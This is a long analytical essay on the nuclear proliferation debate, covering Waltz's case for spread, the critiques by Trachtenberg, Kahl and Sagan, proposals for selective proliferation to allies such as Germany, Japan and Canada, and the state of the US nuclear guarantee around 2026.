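The third premise is that conquest adds little to the security of a state that can retaliate. States that rely on conventional defence want land to fall back on, and sometimes want to strike first. Before 1914 Germany planned to defeat France quickly because it feared a war on two fronts. A nuclear deterrent works equally well from a small territory, so states that want only to be safe have one less reason to fight. A state that wants land for its own sake, as France wanted Alsace-Lorraine, still has that reason to fight, and only the damage it expects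 to suffer holds it back.

Finally, Waltz argued that a defender is normally more determined to keep its own territory than an attacker is to take it. He needed this to resolve the old puzzle of why anyone would believe that the victim of an attack will retaliate, when destroying the enemy's cities at that point gains it nothing and may bring more warheads down on its own. He argued that the attacker cannot count on the victim's restraint, and has even less reason to do so when the victim cares more about what is at stake. He concluded that weak states can make more believable nuclear threats than strong ones, because they could lose everything quickly in a conventional war and have only themselves to protect.

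Waltz acknowledged that the argument about will works only where everyone knows whose territory is at stake. He did not think an Israeli bomb would protect the West Bank, because Israel's claim to it was in dispute. He also thought that nuclear powers could fight over things that mattered little to their rivals, as the United States did for years in Vietnam. He expected nuclear-armed states to avoid fights that threatened anyone's vital interests, but he never claimed that they would not fight at all.

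### Why more nuclear states need not mean more great powers

Waltz could favor both a world with two great powers and the spread of nuclear weapons to more states because he did not think that small arsenals, alone or combined, change which states are great powers. He argued this partly on technical grounds: the quality of warheads, missiles, detection systems and command networks matters more than the size of a force, and combining three second-rate systems does not produce a first-rate one.

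The size of the superpowers' arsenals also protected the balance between them. In 1978 the United States had almost 10,000 strategic warheads, and one study estimated that about 6,400 would survive the best attack the Soviet Union could make in the mid-1980s. About a thousand submarine warheads were enough to destroy three-quarters of Soviet industrial targets. Neither superpower could disarm the other, and a few dozen warheads in a third country would not change that. Waltz admitted that small arsenals had some effect on the superpowers' arms race, because the Soviet Union justified some of its missiles by pointing to China, and those missiles alarmed western Europe. But he thought the superpowers' own plans for fighting a nuclear war drove the race far more.

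Waltz's two arguments seem to contradict each other about uncertainty. He argues that uncertainty about strength causes wars when he defends bipolarity, but that uncertainty about retaliation prevents them when he defends the spread of nuclear weapons. He explained that these are different kinds of uncertainty. A government with conventional forces is unsure whether it will win or lose, and may gamble, while a government facing nuclear retaliation is unsure whether its country will survive. This explanation works as long as no state believes it can destroy all of its rival's weapons in one strike, because a state that believes this is again unsure whether it will win.

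The two arguments are compatible, but in 1981 Waltz's case for spread rested partly on bipolarity. He relied on the superpowers to contain local disasters. If one side in a civil war fired a nuclear weapon, he expected them to issue warnings and assert control. If two small nuclear states confronted each other, he expected both superpowers to back away, because neither would risk more in someone else's crisis than it had in its own. It is less clear who would contain such disasters after 1991, but Waltz did not seem worried. In an interview with Keck (2012), *Kenneth Waltz on “Why Iran Should Get the Bomb”*, he called relations between the United States and China inherently stable, arguing that neither could use its nuclear weapons to attack or intimidate.

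### Who would have the weapons

Many people who accept that deterrence worked between the United States and the Soviet Union doubt that it would work for poorer or less stable states. Waltz thought most of these doubts rested on prejudice, and answered them one at a time.

Waltz argued that unstable governments are the least likely to build a bomb, because the work takes years of steady administration and their leaders are preoccupied with short-term survival. Soldiers who want to seize or keep power, he thought, prefer troops and aircraft, which are more useful in a coup. If a state did start a programme in calm times and finish it in turmoil, he asked, whom would the factions aim at? That is a reasonable question about deliberate use, but it does not address the risk that a faction could seize a weapon and then lose track of it or sell it.

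Waltz discussed two rulers often cited as radical at the time, Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya. Amin stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed that British troops might come. Gaddafi's Libya and Egypt raided each other in July 1977, but both kept the fighting limited. Waltz described such leaders, in the political scientist Shai Feldman's phrase, as "sensitive to costs". He added that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and asked what government would risk losing them. These examples show that erratic rulers can back down when the danger is obvious. But Britain was far stronger than Uganda, so we cannot infer from Amin's caution how he would have behaved with a nuclear weapon of his own.

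Hitler is a harder case. Waltz argued that Hitler calculated realistically between 1936 and 1939, and that the prospect of massive destruction in Germany would have stopped him. He conceded that it is easy to imagine Hitler firing nuclear weapons in 1945, as enemy armies closed in. He replied that Hitler's orders might have been ignored, as he said an order to begin gas warfare was early that year, and that nobody would push a nuclear-armed country to the point of total defeat. The second reply implies that the Allies could not have demanded Germany's unconditional surrender, so a nuclear-armed Hitler might have stayed in power.

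Waltz also did not think civilian control of the military was essential. He pointed out that it was shaky in the Soviet Union and hardly existed in China, where party and army were fused. He expected generals to be wary of nuclear war because they dislike fighting under unfamiliar conditions, and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like. Sagan takes almost the opposite view of officers.

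Waltz thought nuclear blackmail works only in the unusual case where the country making the threat has a nuclear monopoly or has already committed heavily to the conflict. Otherwise, he thought, the threat isn't credible. President Truman may have used nuclear blackmail to get Soviet troops out of Iranian Azerbaijan in 1946, when no other country had the bomb. President Eisenhower may have used it to end the Korean War in 1953, after the United States had lost so many soldiers there that a threat to go further was plausible. In January 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, seemed to threaten massive retaliation for minor provocations, but that spring Vietnamese communist forces besieged and took the French base at Dien Bien Phu anyway.

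### Whether small forces can survive

The four premises are of little use if a new nuclear state's weapons are easy to destroy. Waltz set three requirements for a deterrent force:

- Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back.
- Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm.
- Nobody must be able to set the weapons off by accident or without authority.

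He thought new nuclear states could meet all three. Warheads are small and light, so a state can hide them and move them around. It might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies suspect it has more. An attacker would need to know how many weapons there were and where, and be sure that nobody would move or fire them before the attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised it could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island, but would not guarantee destroying all of them.

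Dispersing and hiding weapons, however, usually makes them harder to control, because more people have to be trusted with them. Waltz said that this is a problem for large arsenals, and that a state with only a handful of bombs can watch over them closely. He also argued that a new nuclear state has a strong incentive to look after its weapons, since an accidental launch could bring retaliation. From this incentive, which is real, he inferred that states will build safe and survivable forces. Sagan disputes that inference.

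### Why the spread must be slow

Waltz concluded in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons is better than either no spread or rapid spread. He thought slow spread gives states time to learn to live with the weapons and to understand the limits they impose. He wanted the United States to judge each case separately, sometimes pressing a country to stop and sometimes quietly letting it go ahead, but he did not want it to give other countries nuclear weapons.

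If everyone can see how much damage nuclear war would do, it isn't obvious why states would need time to learn. A better reason for slow spread is that it limits how many states have crude arsenals at once. Waltz accepted that every nuclear state goes through a period when its arsenal is crude. Suppose that period lasts ten years. Two states have acquired nuclear weapons in the 45 years since he wrote, so on average fewer than one would have had a crude arsenal at any time. With one new nuclear state a year, the average would be ten, and some of them would probably be each other's enemies. Waltz did not say what rate would be too fast.

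Waltz was confident that nuclear weapons would continue to spread slowly even if the superpowers relaxed their opposition. He cited an estimate that more than 40 countries could have built a bomb by then, though very few had. The United States had tolerated Israel's weapons and continued to sell nuclear fuel to India after its 1974 test, and no rush to build weapons had followed. But in those same years it was protecting dozens of allies and pressing other countries to give up their programmes. Waltz called an American security guarantee the strongest means of persuading a country to do without the bomb. The spread may therefore have been slow partly because of the policy that he thought the United States had pursued too hard.

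### If deterrence fails

Waltz wrote that the use of nuclear weapons was unlikely but always possible, and that small states might one day fire some of theirs. He expected them to do so only if their survival was at stake, and said that people should then call it responsible use. He added, "If such states use nuclear weapons, the world will not end." In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz 1990), he rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. He thought a few warheads would sober everyone involved and quickly end the fighting.

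In *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, called the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This is a little harsh on Waltz, who allowed for an occasional failure, but his argument does require every failure to stay small. There is no evidence either way, because no country has used a nuclear weapon against another that could retaliate with its own.

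### Trachtenberg's objection

Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War, reviewed Sagan and Waltz's joint book in The National Interest. His criticism, unlike Sagan's, applies even if every state has invulnerable weapons under perfect control. If both governments in a dispute believe Waltz, each is sure that nuclear war is unthinkable for the other, so each expects the other to give way and neither does. Dean Rusk, then US secretary of state, said in 1961 that one of the quickest ways to get a nuclear war is to persuade two sides that neither will fight.

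A 2 per cent chance of nuclear war may be enough to stop an attacker, but the defender faces the same chance if it resists. If both value the prize equally, we cannot predict from the risk alone which of them will yield. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Trachtenberg described such crises as contests in risk-taking. In the past the weaker side tended to give way, so military strength helped predict how a dispute would end. If relative strength no longer matters, as Waltz claimed, the advantage goes to whoever seems more willing to run risks, which gives governments a reason to cultivate a reputation for toughness.

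Waltz argued that the challenger backs down because the defender cares more about the outcome and both sides know it. In 1956, for example, the United States assured Moscow that it would not interfere when Soviet forces crushed the revolt in Hungary, which mattered far more to the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg replied that it is often unclear who the defender is. In 1914 Austria-Hungary believed that it was protecting itself from terrorism based in Serbia, and Russia believed that it was protecting Serbia. In 1939 neither Britain nor Germany wanted a war with the other over Poland, but each hoped that the other would give way.

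The most serious difficulty for Waltz is that his argument about will is strongest for the kind of attack that nuclear-armed states have least often considered, an invasion of a country's undisputed homeland. Most of the dangerous disputes between them concern places that both sides claim or feel bound to protect. Waltz would say that fights over such places can stay limited because neither country's survival is at stake. That may be true, but the two governments have to agree on where the limit is.

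Waltz thought that the prospect of retaliation by even a tenth of the missiles in Cuba ruled out an American attack in 1962. Trachtenberg disagreed, pointing out that American leaders accepted the confrontation although Rusk had warned that it could lead to general war. He thought that without a settlement the United States would probably have invaded by the end of October, even though its leaders believed that some of the missiles were ready to fire. He also noted that Soviet policy hardened after the country's first nuclear test in 1949, when Waltz would have expected more caution. The test may have encouraged Moscow, but so may the communist victory in China that year.

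In Trachtenberg's account, American nuclear superiority kept the early crises under control, and by the time that superiority ended in late 1963, the two sides had reached a political understanding over Europe. If he is right, the most dangerous pairs of nuclear-armed states are those with roughly equal forces and an unsettled quarrel, which are the pairs Waltz expected nuclear weapons to calm.

### Iran and Kahl's reply

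In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012), Waltz applied his theory to the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme, which he thought could end in three ways. Sanctions and diplomacy might persuade Iran to give up the programme, though he thought this unlikely. Iran might stop just short of a weapon, with the ability to build one quickly. Or it might test a bomb, which he thought would probably be the best outcome. He blamed the region's instability on Israel's nuclear monopoly, which Israel had defended by bombing reactors in Iraq and Syria, and he expected a rival to balance it sooner or later. But Israel carried out those raids with conventional aircraft, so its neighbours would have had reason to fear its air force even if it had no nuclear weapons.

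Waltz correctly predicted that an Iran able to build a bomb quickly, but without one, would frighten Israel without deterring it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) treats the Middle East conflict of 2023–25 as the first regional war in which Iran had this capability. The conflict ended with Israel and the United States bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which confirms that being close to a bomb can invite an attack. We can't tell from this case whether having a bomb would have brought the stability that Waltz promised.

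Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's senior official for the Middle East until late 2011, replied to Waltz in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2012. He had already set out much of his view that June in *Risk and Rivalry* (Kahl, Dalton and Irvine 2012), which concluded that Iran's rulers were not suicidal and that nuclear deterrence would work on them. Kahl therefore agreed with Waltz that Iran would probably not use a bomb deliberately or give one to terrorists. Iran's rulers also had a lot to lose. RUSI's *Is a Nuclear Iran as Dangerous As We Think?* quotes an estimate that greater Tehran holds a fifth of the country's population and half of its industry.

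Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons make states more cautious, because new owners realize that they have become targets. Kahl called this a bad misreading of history, and in Kahl and Waltz he cited research suggesting that new nuclear states are often more reckless in low-level conflicts. He expected a nuclear-armed Iran to support more terrorism, protected by its bomb. The June report had warned that a sharper rivalry with Israel would carry "some inherent risk of inadvertent nuclear war", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Attacking Iran Likely Counter-Productive, Think Tank Warns* (2012).

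Waltz's examples are weaker than he suggested. He wrote that China became much less bellicose after its first nuclear test in 1964, but it fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969. He wrote that India and Pakistan had become more cautious, but they fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested. In *The Upside of a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (Tobia 2012), he said that getting the bomb had calmed things down in every case. Yet when Keck asked him that same month about North Korea, which had shelled a South Korean island in 2010, he said only that it had not become much more aggressive. That claim is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that the bomb makes every state behave better.

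Waltz's reply to Kahl did not depend on that idea. According to the summary of *Iran and the Bomb* (Kahl and Waltz 2012), he maintained that nuclear deterrence enhances stability and was prepared to accept more low-level conflict in exchange. That trade is easier to accept if, like Waltz, one measures peace by the absence of major war. It also assumes that low-level conflicts between nuclear-armed states will not escalate, which Kahl was unwilling to assume.

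## The case for spreading nuclear weapons only to trusted states

Waltz thought nuclear weapons would make almost any government careful. A narrower position is that only a few more states should get them. Its supporters usually accept that deterrence works but would rather not depend on it everywhere. They have to explain both why the chosen states should arm and how to stop the others from doing the same.

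### What the arithmetic supports

In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) assumed that a conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. They concluded that as more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance of a two-sided conflict turning nuclear rises at first, then falls, and reaches zero once every state has them.

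Counting pairs of states reproduces this pattern. If *k* of *n* states have nuclear weapons, each of them pairs with each of the *n* − *k* non-nuclear states, which makes *k*(*n* − *k*) mixed pairs. Twenty states form 190 pairs in all.

| Nuclear-armed states out of 20 | Mixed pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10% |
| 2 | 36 | 19% |
| 5 | 75 | 39% |
| 10 | 100 | 53% |
| 15 | 75 | 39% |
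| 19 | 19 | 10% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |

The count is cruder than their model, which is about the chance that a conflict turns nuclear. The two match only if every pair is equally likely to fight and every mixed conflict is equally likely to turn nuclear.

Taken literally, the count of mixed pairs, in which one state is nuclear-armed and the other is not, is a poor argument for arming a few trusted states. If *k* of *n* states are armed, arming one more changes the number of mixed pairs by *n* − 2*k* − 1, which is positive until about half of all states are armed. The United Nations has 193 members, nine of them nuclear-armed, so there are 9 × 184 = 1,656 mixed pairs today. Arming three more states would raise that to 12 × 181 = 2,172, so the count supports arming either no more states or nearly all of them.

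The count favours selection only if some pairs matter more than others, which they do. Suppose we count only pairs that could plausibly fight. Arming a state then removes one mixed pair for each of its nuclear-armed enemies and adds one for each unarmed enemy. Japan's most likely adversaries are China, Russia and North Korea, all armed, so a Japanese bomb would remove three mixed pairs and add few or none. An Iranian bomb would remove the pairs with Israel and the United States but add pairs with Saudi Arabia and Iran's other unarmed rivals.

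This all assumes that two nuclear-armed states will not use the weapons on each other. If a conflict between two armed states were even a fifth as likely to turn nuclear as a mixed one, a world of twenty armed states would carry as much risk as 38 mixed pairs, slightly more than a world with only two armed states. The count also leaves out accidents and wars that draw in allies.

### Mearsheimer on Germany and Ukraine

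In his 1990 article on Europe's future, Mearsheimer argued that if the superpowers withdrew, the best remaining hope was a limited spread of nuclear weapons, ideally to Germany alone. He chose Germany because it could afford a force that would survive an attack, would feel insecure without one, and was strong enough to destabilize the whole continent if it sought security by other means, such as dominating the countries to its east.

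He did not want those eastern countries to acquire nuclear weapons as well. They would struggle to protect small arsenals, their leaders might not grasp what nuclear war meant, and every new arsenal would increase the risk of an accident. He also expected that neighbours would be tempted to attack a state that was still building its first weapons. The existing nuclear powers, whose departure had created the problem, would therefore have to discourage such attacks and help the new nuclear state build a force that could survive one.

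Others saw a German bomb as a threat. According to an article in American Affairs, the *New York Times* reported in March 1992 on a Pentagon document warning that Germany and Japan might become nuclear states. By then Germany had renounced nuclear weapons again, in the 1990 treaty that settled its reunification. American troops stayed in Germany, so it never faced the choice Mearsheimer had in mind.

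In "The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1993), Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep the Soviet weapons on its soil. Ukraine had a long, open border with Russia and a history of Russian rule. Its conventional forces could not hold off a nuclear-armed Russia, and he thought no outside power would give it a serious guarantee. He also predicted that Ukraine would keep the weapons whatever Washington wanted, but in 1994 it agreed to give them up in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022.

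Mearsheimer wrongly predicted that Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons, but he was right that it had reason to fear Russia. It is harder to say whether a Ukrainian arsenal would have kept the Russians out. Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine would have needed time to gain control of the warheads, and Russia would have had a strong reason to act before it did. Steven Miller, who wrote the opposing article in the same issue, expected the attempt to badly damage relations between the two countries. Both men may have been right, since a finished deterrent might have protected Ukraine but the effort to build one might have started a war.

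### Canada, Germany and Japan

In their *Foreign Affairs* article of November 2025, Graefrath and Raymond choose Canada, Germany and Japan as candidates for nuclear weapons partly because they consider them stable, rational states with professional armed forces under firm civilian control. They reject the usual view that nuclear weapons free a state to prey on others, arguing that this view assumes all new nuclear states behave alike. They expect the weapons to strengthen international rules, including the rule against conquest, if the new owners are committed to those rules.

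They think the United States stays in Europe because Germany has no nuclear deterrent, and British and French forces are not enough to reassure the rest of the continent. Germany has promised to spend 5 per cent of its national income on defence, but rebuilding its conventional forces will take years and many Germans are reluctant to serve. A nuclear force would protect Germany if the Americans left suddenly.

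Japan's role would be to contain China. China may doubt that the United States would risk nuclear war over East Asia, but Japan cannot leave the region, so Graefrath and Raymond think it could protect its neighbours more credibly. Japan would still face the same problem of extended deterrence as the United States. The Philippine government would have to believe that Japan would risk its own cities to defend the Philippines, and those cities are much closer to China's missiles than American cities are.

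Canada is the oddest candidate of the three. Graefrath and Raymond accept that it faces no immediate threat to its territory, and that the United States and Canada would fight together in almost any war over North America. An attacker already has to expect American retaliation, so a Canadian bomb would add little deterrence. But they argue that it would free American forces for other tasks and help Canada defend itself alone if relations with Washington kept getting worse.

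The United States would give the three states public support, diplomatic cover and advice on keeping the weapons under control. Each would legally withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and consider promising never to use nuclear weapons first. Graefrath and Raymond concede that more arsenals would somewhat raise the chance of accidental nuclear war, but they think the added risk is small and worth taking. They expect public opposition to be the hardest obstacle, especially in Japan.

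### Whether the spread would stop there

American officials had considered much of this before. Van Hooft (2026) recounts in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that President Eisenhower thought it fair to let allies have nuclear weapons and saw it as a way to bring American troops home from Europe. His administration and the next two studied several arrangements for allowing allies to have them. Germany was the obstacle, because its neighbours and the Soviet Union would not tolerate a West German bomb, while West Germany refused to depend completely on the United States.

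Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, criticized such plans in his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay "Nuclear Sharing: NATO and the N+1 Country". If *N* countries have the bomb, the N+1 country is the next one to want it. There is always another such country, and each can present itself as the one sensible exception. France argued that no ally will sacrifice its own cities for someone else's, and West Germany could have made the same argument just as well. Wohlstetter also doubted that allies could afford forces capable of surviving a Soviet attack.

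Such plans assumed that Washington could choose who got the weapons and could stay out of their owners' wars. In his 1965 essay, quoted by Dalton, Foster called these assumptions "implausible and inconsistent". They conflict because Washington restrains its allies mainly by being closely involved in their defence, and the point of arming them is to be less involved. Foster concluded that preventing the spread was worth rather large sacrifices.

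Graefrath and Raymond reply that nuclear weapons spread along existing rivalries between neighbours, as they did from India to Pakistan. Nobody expects Mexico to build a bomb because Canada has one. Britain and France already have their own weapons, and Poland might settle for a share in another country's. They admit that a Japanese bomb might prompt South Korea to build one, but think its alliance with the United States gives it much less reason to. They add that South Korea would be a safe owner in any case, so their article already allows for a fourth nuclear state beyond the three it proposes.

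Dalton expects Poland to follow Germany in acquiring nuclear weapons, and South Korea to follow Japan. He also asks why Russia and China should not arm their own friends if the United States arms its allies. Russia has already stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus. In *The Perils of “Selective Proliferation” for U.S. Allies and the Global Order*, Albessard (2025) adds that Germany and Japan were among the main countries that Washington and Moscow wanted to restrain when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thinks the treaty would not survive their departure.

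The record partly supports both sides. Predictions of a rush to the bomb have usually been wrong, and the India–Pakistan pattern is real. But no non-nuclear member has left the treaty with American encouragement, so we can infer little from the slow spread since 1970 about what would happen if three did. The rivalry rule also makes South Korea a fairly clear candidate to seek the bomb.

A trusted state may not stay trustworthy. The Soviet Union helped China build its bomb, and the two countries fought on their border in 1969. The United States chose to overlook Pakistan's bomb programme, and Dalton notes that Pakistani technology later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya. Even a democratic ally can behave recklessly. In 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, sent drones over Pyongyang, which Dalton describes as an attempt to provoke an attack that would let him declare martial law.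 Graefrath and Raymond accept that the United States would lose some influence over its allies. But they value that influence only as a means of preventing any one power from dominating Europe or East Asia, and think nuclear weapons would do that more reliably.

### The dangerous interval

Even if the spread stopped at three, each would have to get through the years before its arsenal was ready. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance*, argue that the risks depend on what Washington does during those years. It could stand aside, which they call unmanaged proliferation, or help build and protect the arsenal, which they call managed proliferation.

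An ally left to itself would face three dangers in turn. Its enemies might attack the programme before it produced a weapon, as Israel and the United States did to Iran in 2025 and 2026. After building its first weapons, the ally would enter a "valley of vulnerability", with an arsenal much smaller than its rivals'. Once its force was secure, rivals might still use conventional attacks or smaller provocations that a nuclear threat would not deter, especially if the ally had paid for the bomb by cutting its other forces.

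Japan would find it hard to build a bomb in the face of Chinese opposition. Montgomery and Yoshihara estimate that China has about 600 nuclear warheads, three times as many as in 2020, and China also has accurate conventional missiles that can reach every part of Japan. It could start with milder measures. It could curb tourism and boycott goods, as it did in 2016 and 2017 to punish South Korea for hosting an American missile-defence system, or crowd the waters around the disputed Senkaku Islands with coast guard ships. Montgomery and Yoshihara think China would be most likely to strike if the alliance between Japan and the United States seemed to be weakening, but doubts about that alliance are also the main reason Japan would want a bomb.

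Some supporters answer, as Waltz does, that a small arsenal is enough, which would make the valley short. Montgomery and Yoshihara quote the political scientist Peter Feaver, who overstated the opposing case in 1997 when he wrote that no nation had relied on minimum deterrence "for very long". China kept a small arsenal for about half a century after its first test. But its force was still very young when it faced the Soviet Union in 1969, an experience Japan would not want to repeat.

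Managed proliferation would reduce these dangers, but the United States would have to supply technology, keep its guarantee in place and perhaps strengthen it. Montgomery and Yoshihara conclude that this defeats the policy's purpose, which was to let the United States do less. Graefrath and Raymond seem to expect American protection to continue for a while, since they discuss what the new nuclear states should promise while still under it. A supporter could say that these burdens would end once the new arsenal was ready, whereas those of extended deterrence continue indefinitely. That is a fair reply if Japan's arsenal could eventually match the threat it needs to deter. But if China's arsenal keeps growing, the United States may never be able to leave safely.

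According to Albessard, internal Japanese government studies in 1968, 1970 and 1995 all concluded that a bomb would probably make the country less secure. They cited the risk of preventive attack, sanctions and isolation, as well as the lack of anywhere to test. They also cited the strain on the alliance, which matters less if the alliance is failing anyway.

### The American guarantee in 2026

In June 2026 Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the US nuclear guarantee is failing. The Dickey Center's *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026) summarizes their warning that unless the United States reforms its strategy, vulnerable allies may rush to build their own arsenals, with dangerous consequences. The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken* gives their reasons. During the Cold War a Soviet conquest of western Europe would have shifted the global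 balance of power, so the United States had a large stake of its own in preventing it. Lind and Press think today's threats from Russia and North Korea are regional, and that an American president has much less reason to risk nuclear war over them.

The Cipher Brief's author replies that about 100 American nuclear bombs remain in Europe and that Washington has no plan to remove them. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told NATO defence ministers that the United States would continue to provide its nuclear deterrent. In a 2021 book, however, he allowed that the selective spread of nuclear weapons might become necessary if China's conventional forces could defeat even a united coalition.

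The official documents are less clear than Colby's statement. Van Hooft reads the 2026 National Defense Strategy as keeping the nuclear guarantee for Europe while handing conventional defence over to Europeans. Congressional researchers found no explicit mention of extended deterrence in the strategy, according to Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, expect the credibility of American commitments to erode whatever Washington does.

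Among the allies, the idea has gone furthest in South Korea. Montgomery and Yoshihara report that a large majority of the public and many conservative politicians favour a national bomb, but only a minority of the strategic elite does. In Japan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi hinted in November 2025 at revisiting the country's three non-nuclear principles, and the next month an unnamed adviser reportedly said that Japan should have nuclear weapons. Takaichi later reaffirmed the principles. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said in February 2026 that his country should begin work on nuclear defences. Graefrath and Raymond include Canada in their list of friendly states with a public debate, but Dalton does not.

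Most of these governments are looking at options short of building their own bomb. Poland has asked to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, under which American weapons stay in American custody on allied soil, and South Korean leaders have asked about similar arrangements. In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a larger French arsenal and joint exercises with several allies. Many allies are also buying long-range conventional missiles. Van Hooft doubts that several states will rush to build bombs at the same time, partly because that would be hard to hide. He expects more of them to make quiet technical preparations instead, and the new missiles would shorten the remaining work because they bring a state close to having a way to deliver a warhead.

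## Sagan's case that military organizations make deterrence fail

Graefrath and Raymond chose Canada, Germany and Japan partly because their armed forces are professional and obey civilians. Sagan built much of his case against the spread of nuclear weapons on the record of the United States, whose armed forces also fit that description. He set out the argument in a 1994 article, "The Perils of Proliferation", and revised it as a chapter, *More Will Be Worse*, in his joint book with Waltz. He accepts that nuclear war would be a disaster for any state and that leaders can see this, but not that states will therefore look after their weapons properly.

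### Organizations in place of rational states

Sagan assumes that leaders mean to act sensibly, but that they depend on large organizations to tell them what is happening, offer them options and carry out their orders. His theory therefore does not need a foolish or unstable leader. Many earlier critics of deterrence feared that some leaders would lack the intelligence or emotional stability to be deterred, and Waltz answered that even Amin and Gaddafi backed down when the danger was plain.

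Sagan took two ideas from organization theory. One is that large organizations have only limited, or "bounded", rationality. They can't think through every decision afresh, so they rely on standard procedures. Instead of searching for the best option, they often accept the first one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. They look for information where they have looked before. They lose sight of their overall purpose and concentrate on narrow goals. An air force ordered to save money on its bases may crowd its bombers together where one attack could destroy them.

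The other idea is that groups within an organization want different things. The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that sales and production departments conflict in every firm, as do doctors and administrators in hospitals. In the armed forces, the crews who operate a weapon may disagree with their commanders, and each service competes with the others. A decision may therefore serve one unit's budget or independence at the country's expense. In a related argument, Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, holds that soldiers protect their organizations by favouring doctrines and deployments that make war more likely, though he rejects the old charge that they start wars because war is their livelihood.

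Sagan accused Waltz of confusing what rational states should do with what real states will do. In his earlier *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz had said he did not need to assume rationality, because states that do badly either copy the successful ones or fall by the wayside. Sagan accepted this, but pointed out that for a nuclear-armed state, falling by the wayside means using its nuclear weapons.

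Both sides agree on what stable deterrence requires, as Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, points out:

- Nobody must start a preventive war while one state has the bomb and its rival is still building one.
- Both states must have a second-strike capability.
- Nobody must use a weapon by accident or without authority.

Waltz trusted that states' incentives would lead them to meet the conditions for deterrence, but Sagan thought that armed forces, if left to themselves, would often fail to do so.

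Sagan took most of his evidence from the United States, partly because more of its records are open and partly because he considered it a hard test for his theory. American forces are highly professional and under firm civilian control, so if they have these faults, other countries' forces probably have them too, and worse. He expected many new nuclear states to have military governments or weak civilian ones. Officers who spend their time governing, or who are promoted because a nervous ruler trusts their loyalty, tend to become less competent at handling weapons.

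The United States is a hard test of organization theory in only some respects, however. It had thousands of weapons on several continents, many of them ready for use at short notice, and the theory predicts that such conditions make accidents more likely. A state with ten bombs in one guarded place might have fewer accidents even if its officers were worse.

### Officers and preventive war

Waltz thought preventive attacks were unlikely. A state could strike without fear of nuclear retaliation while its rival had no bomb, but it would have to repeat the attack or occupy the country unless it destroyed the rival's ability to restart its weapons program. Once the rival had even a rudimentary nuclear force, he thought the risk of retaliation would rule out an attack. He also believed that soldiers are no more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis.

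Sagan accepted that this might be true of military interventions in general. After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, President Truman's senior officers and civilian advisers all recommended against using atomic bombs in Korea. But he thought officers were particularly drawn to preventive war. They tend to believe that war is inevitable in the long run, so it is better to fight while ahead. They learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, and give less weight to diplomatic and moral consequences. They like offensive plans, which let them choose when and where to fight. They also see governing the defeated country as someone else's job, so they rarely think far past the end of the fighting.

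The American record from 1945 to 1954 has many examples of this reasoning. In September 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, advised in a top-secret report that the United States could not afford to let a potential enemy strike the first blow. In April 1950 a National Security Council paper, NSC-68, argued against a preventive nuclear attack because the Soviet Union would probably not surrender and could still overrun most of Eurasia, many Americans would find the attack repugnant, and allies would too, making it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. Truman said publicly that year that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and in September he dismissed the commandant of the Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, for advocating it to the press.

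American officers continued to argue for preventive war after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, though by Waltz's reasoning the test should soon have ended such talk. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the air force chief of staff, warned the Joint Chiefs that Soviet forces would eventually be able to destroy the United States. If the United States had not achieved its objectives by then, he wrote, it must be prepared to support decisions that "might involve general war". Project Control, an Air War College study from the same period, proposed taking control of Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from eastern Europe and abandoned its alliance with China. State Department officials complained that this was preventive war in another form. In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the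 National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a successful outcome in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.

President Eisenhower rejected preventive war. According to Sagan, he had no moral objection to it, but he doubted that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and hoped its system would eventually collapse from within. He also asked what the United States would do with a victory. In June 1954 he told a group of officers to imagine everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok without government or communications, "just an area of starvation and disaster".

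Waltz could reply that the civilians overruled the officers and no preventive war took place. Sagan himself says that his evidence does not show that the United States almost launched one. He answers that the officers lost the argument because two presidents had wider concerns and the power to insist on them, but in a new nuclear state the officers may be the government.

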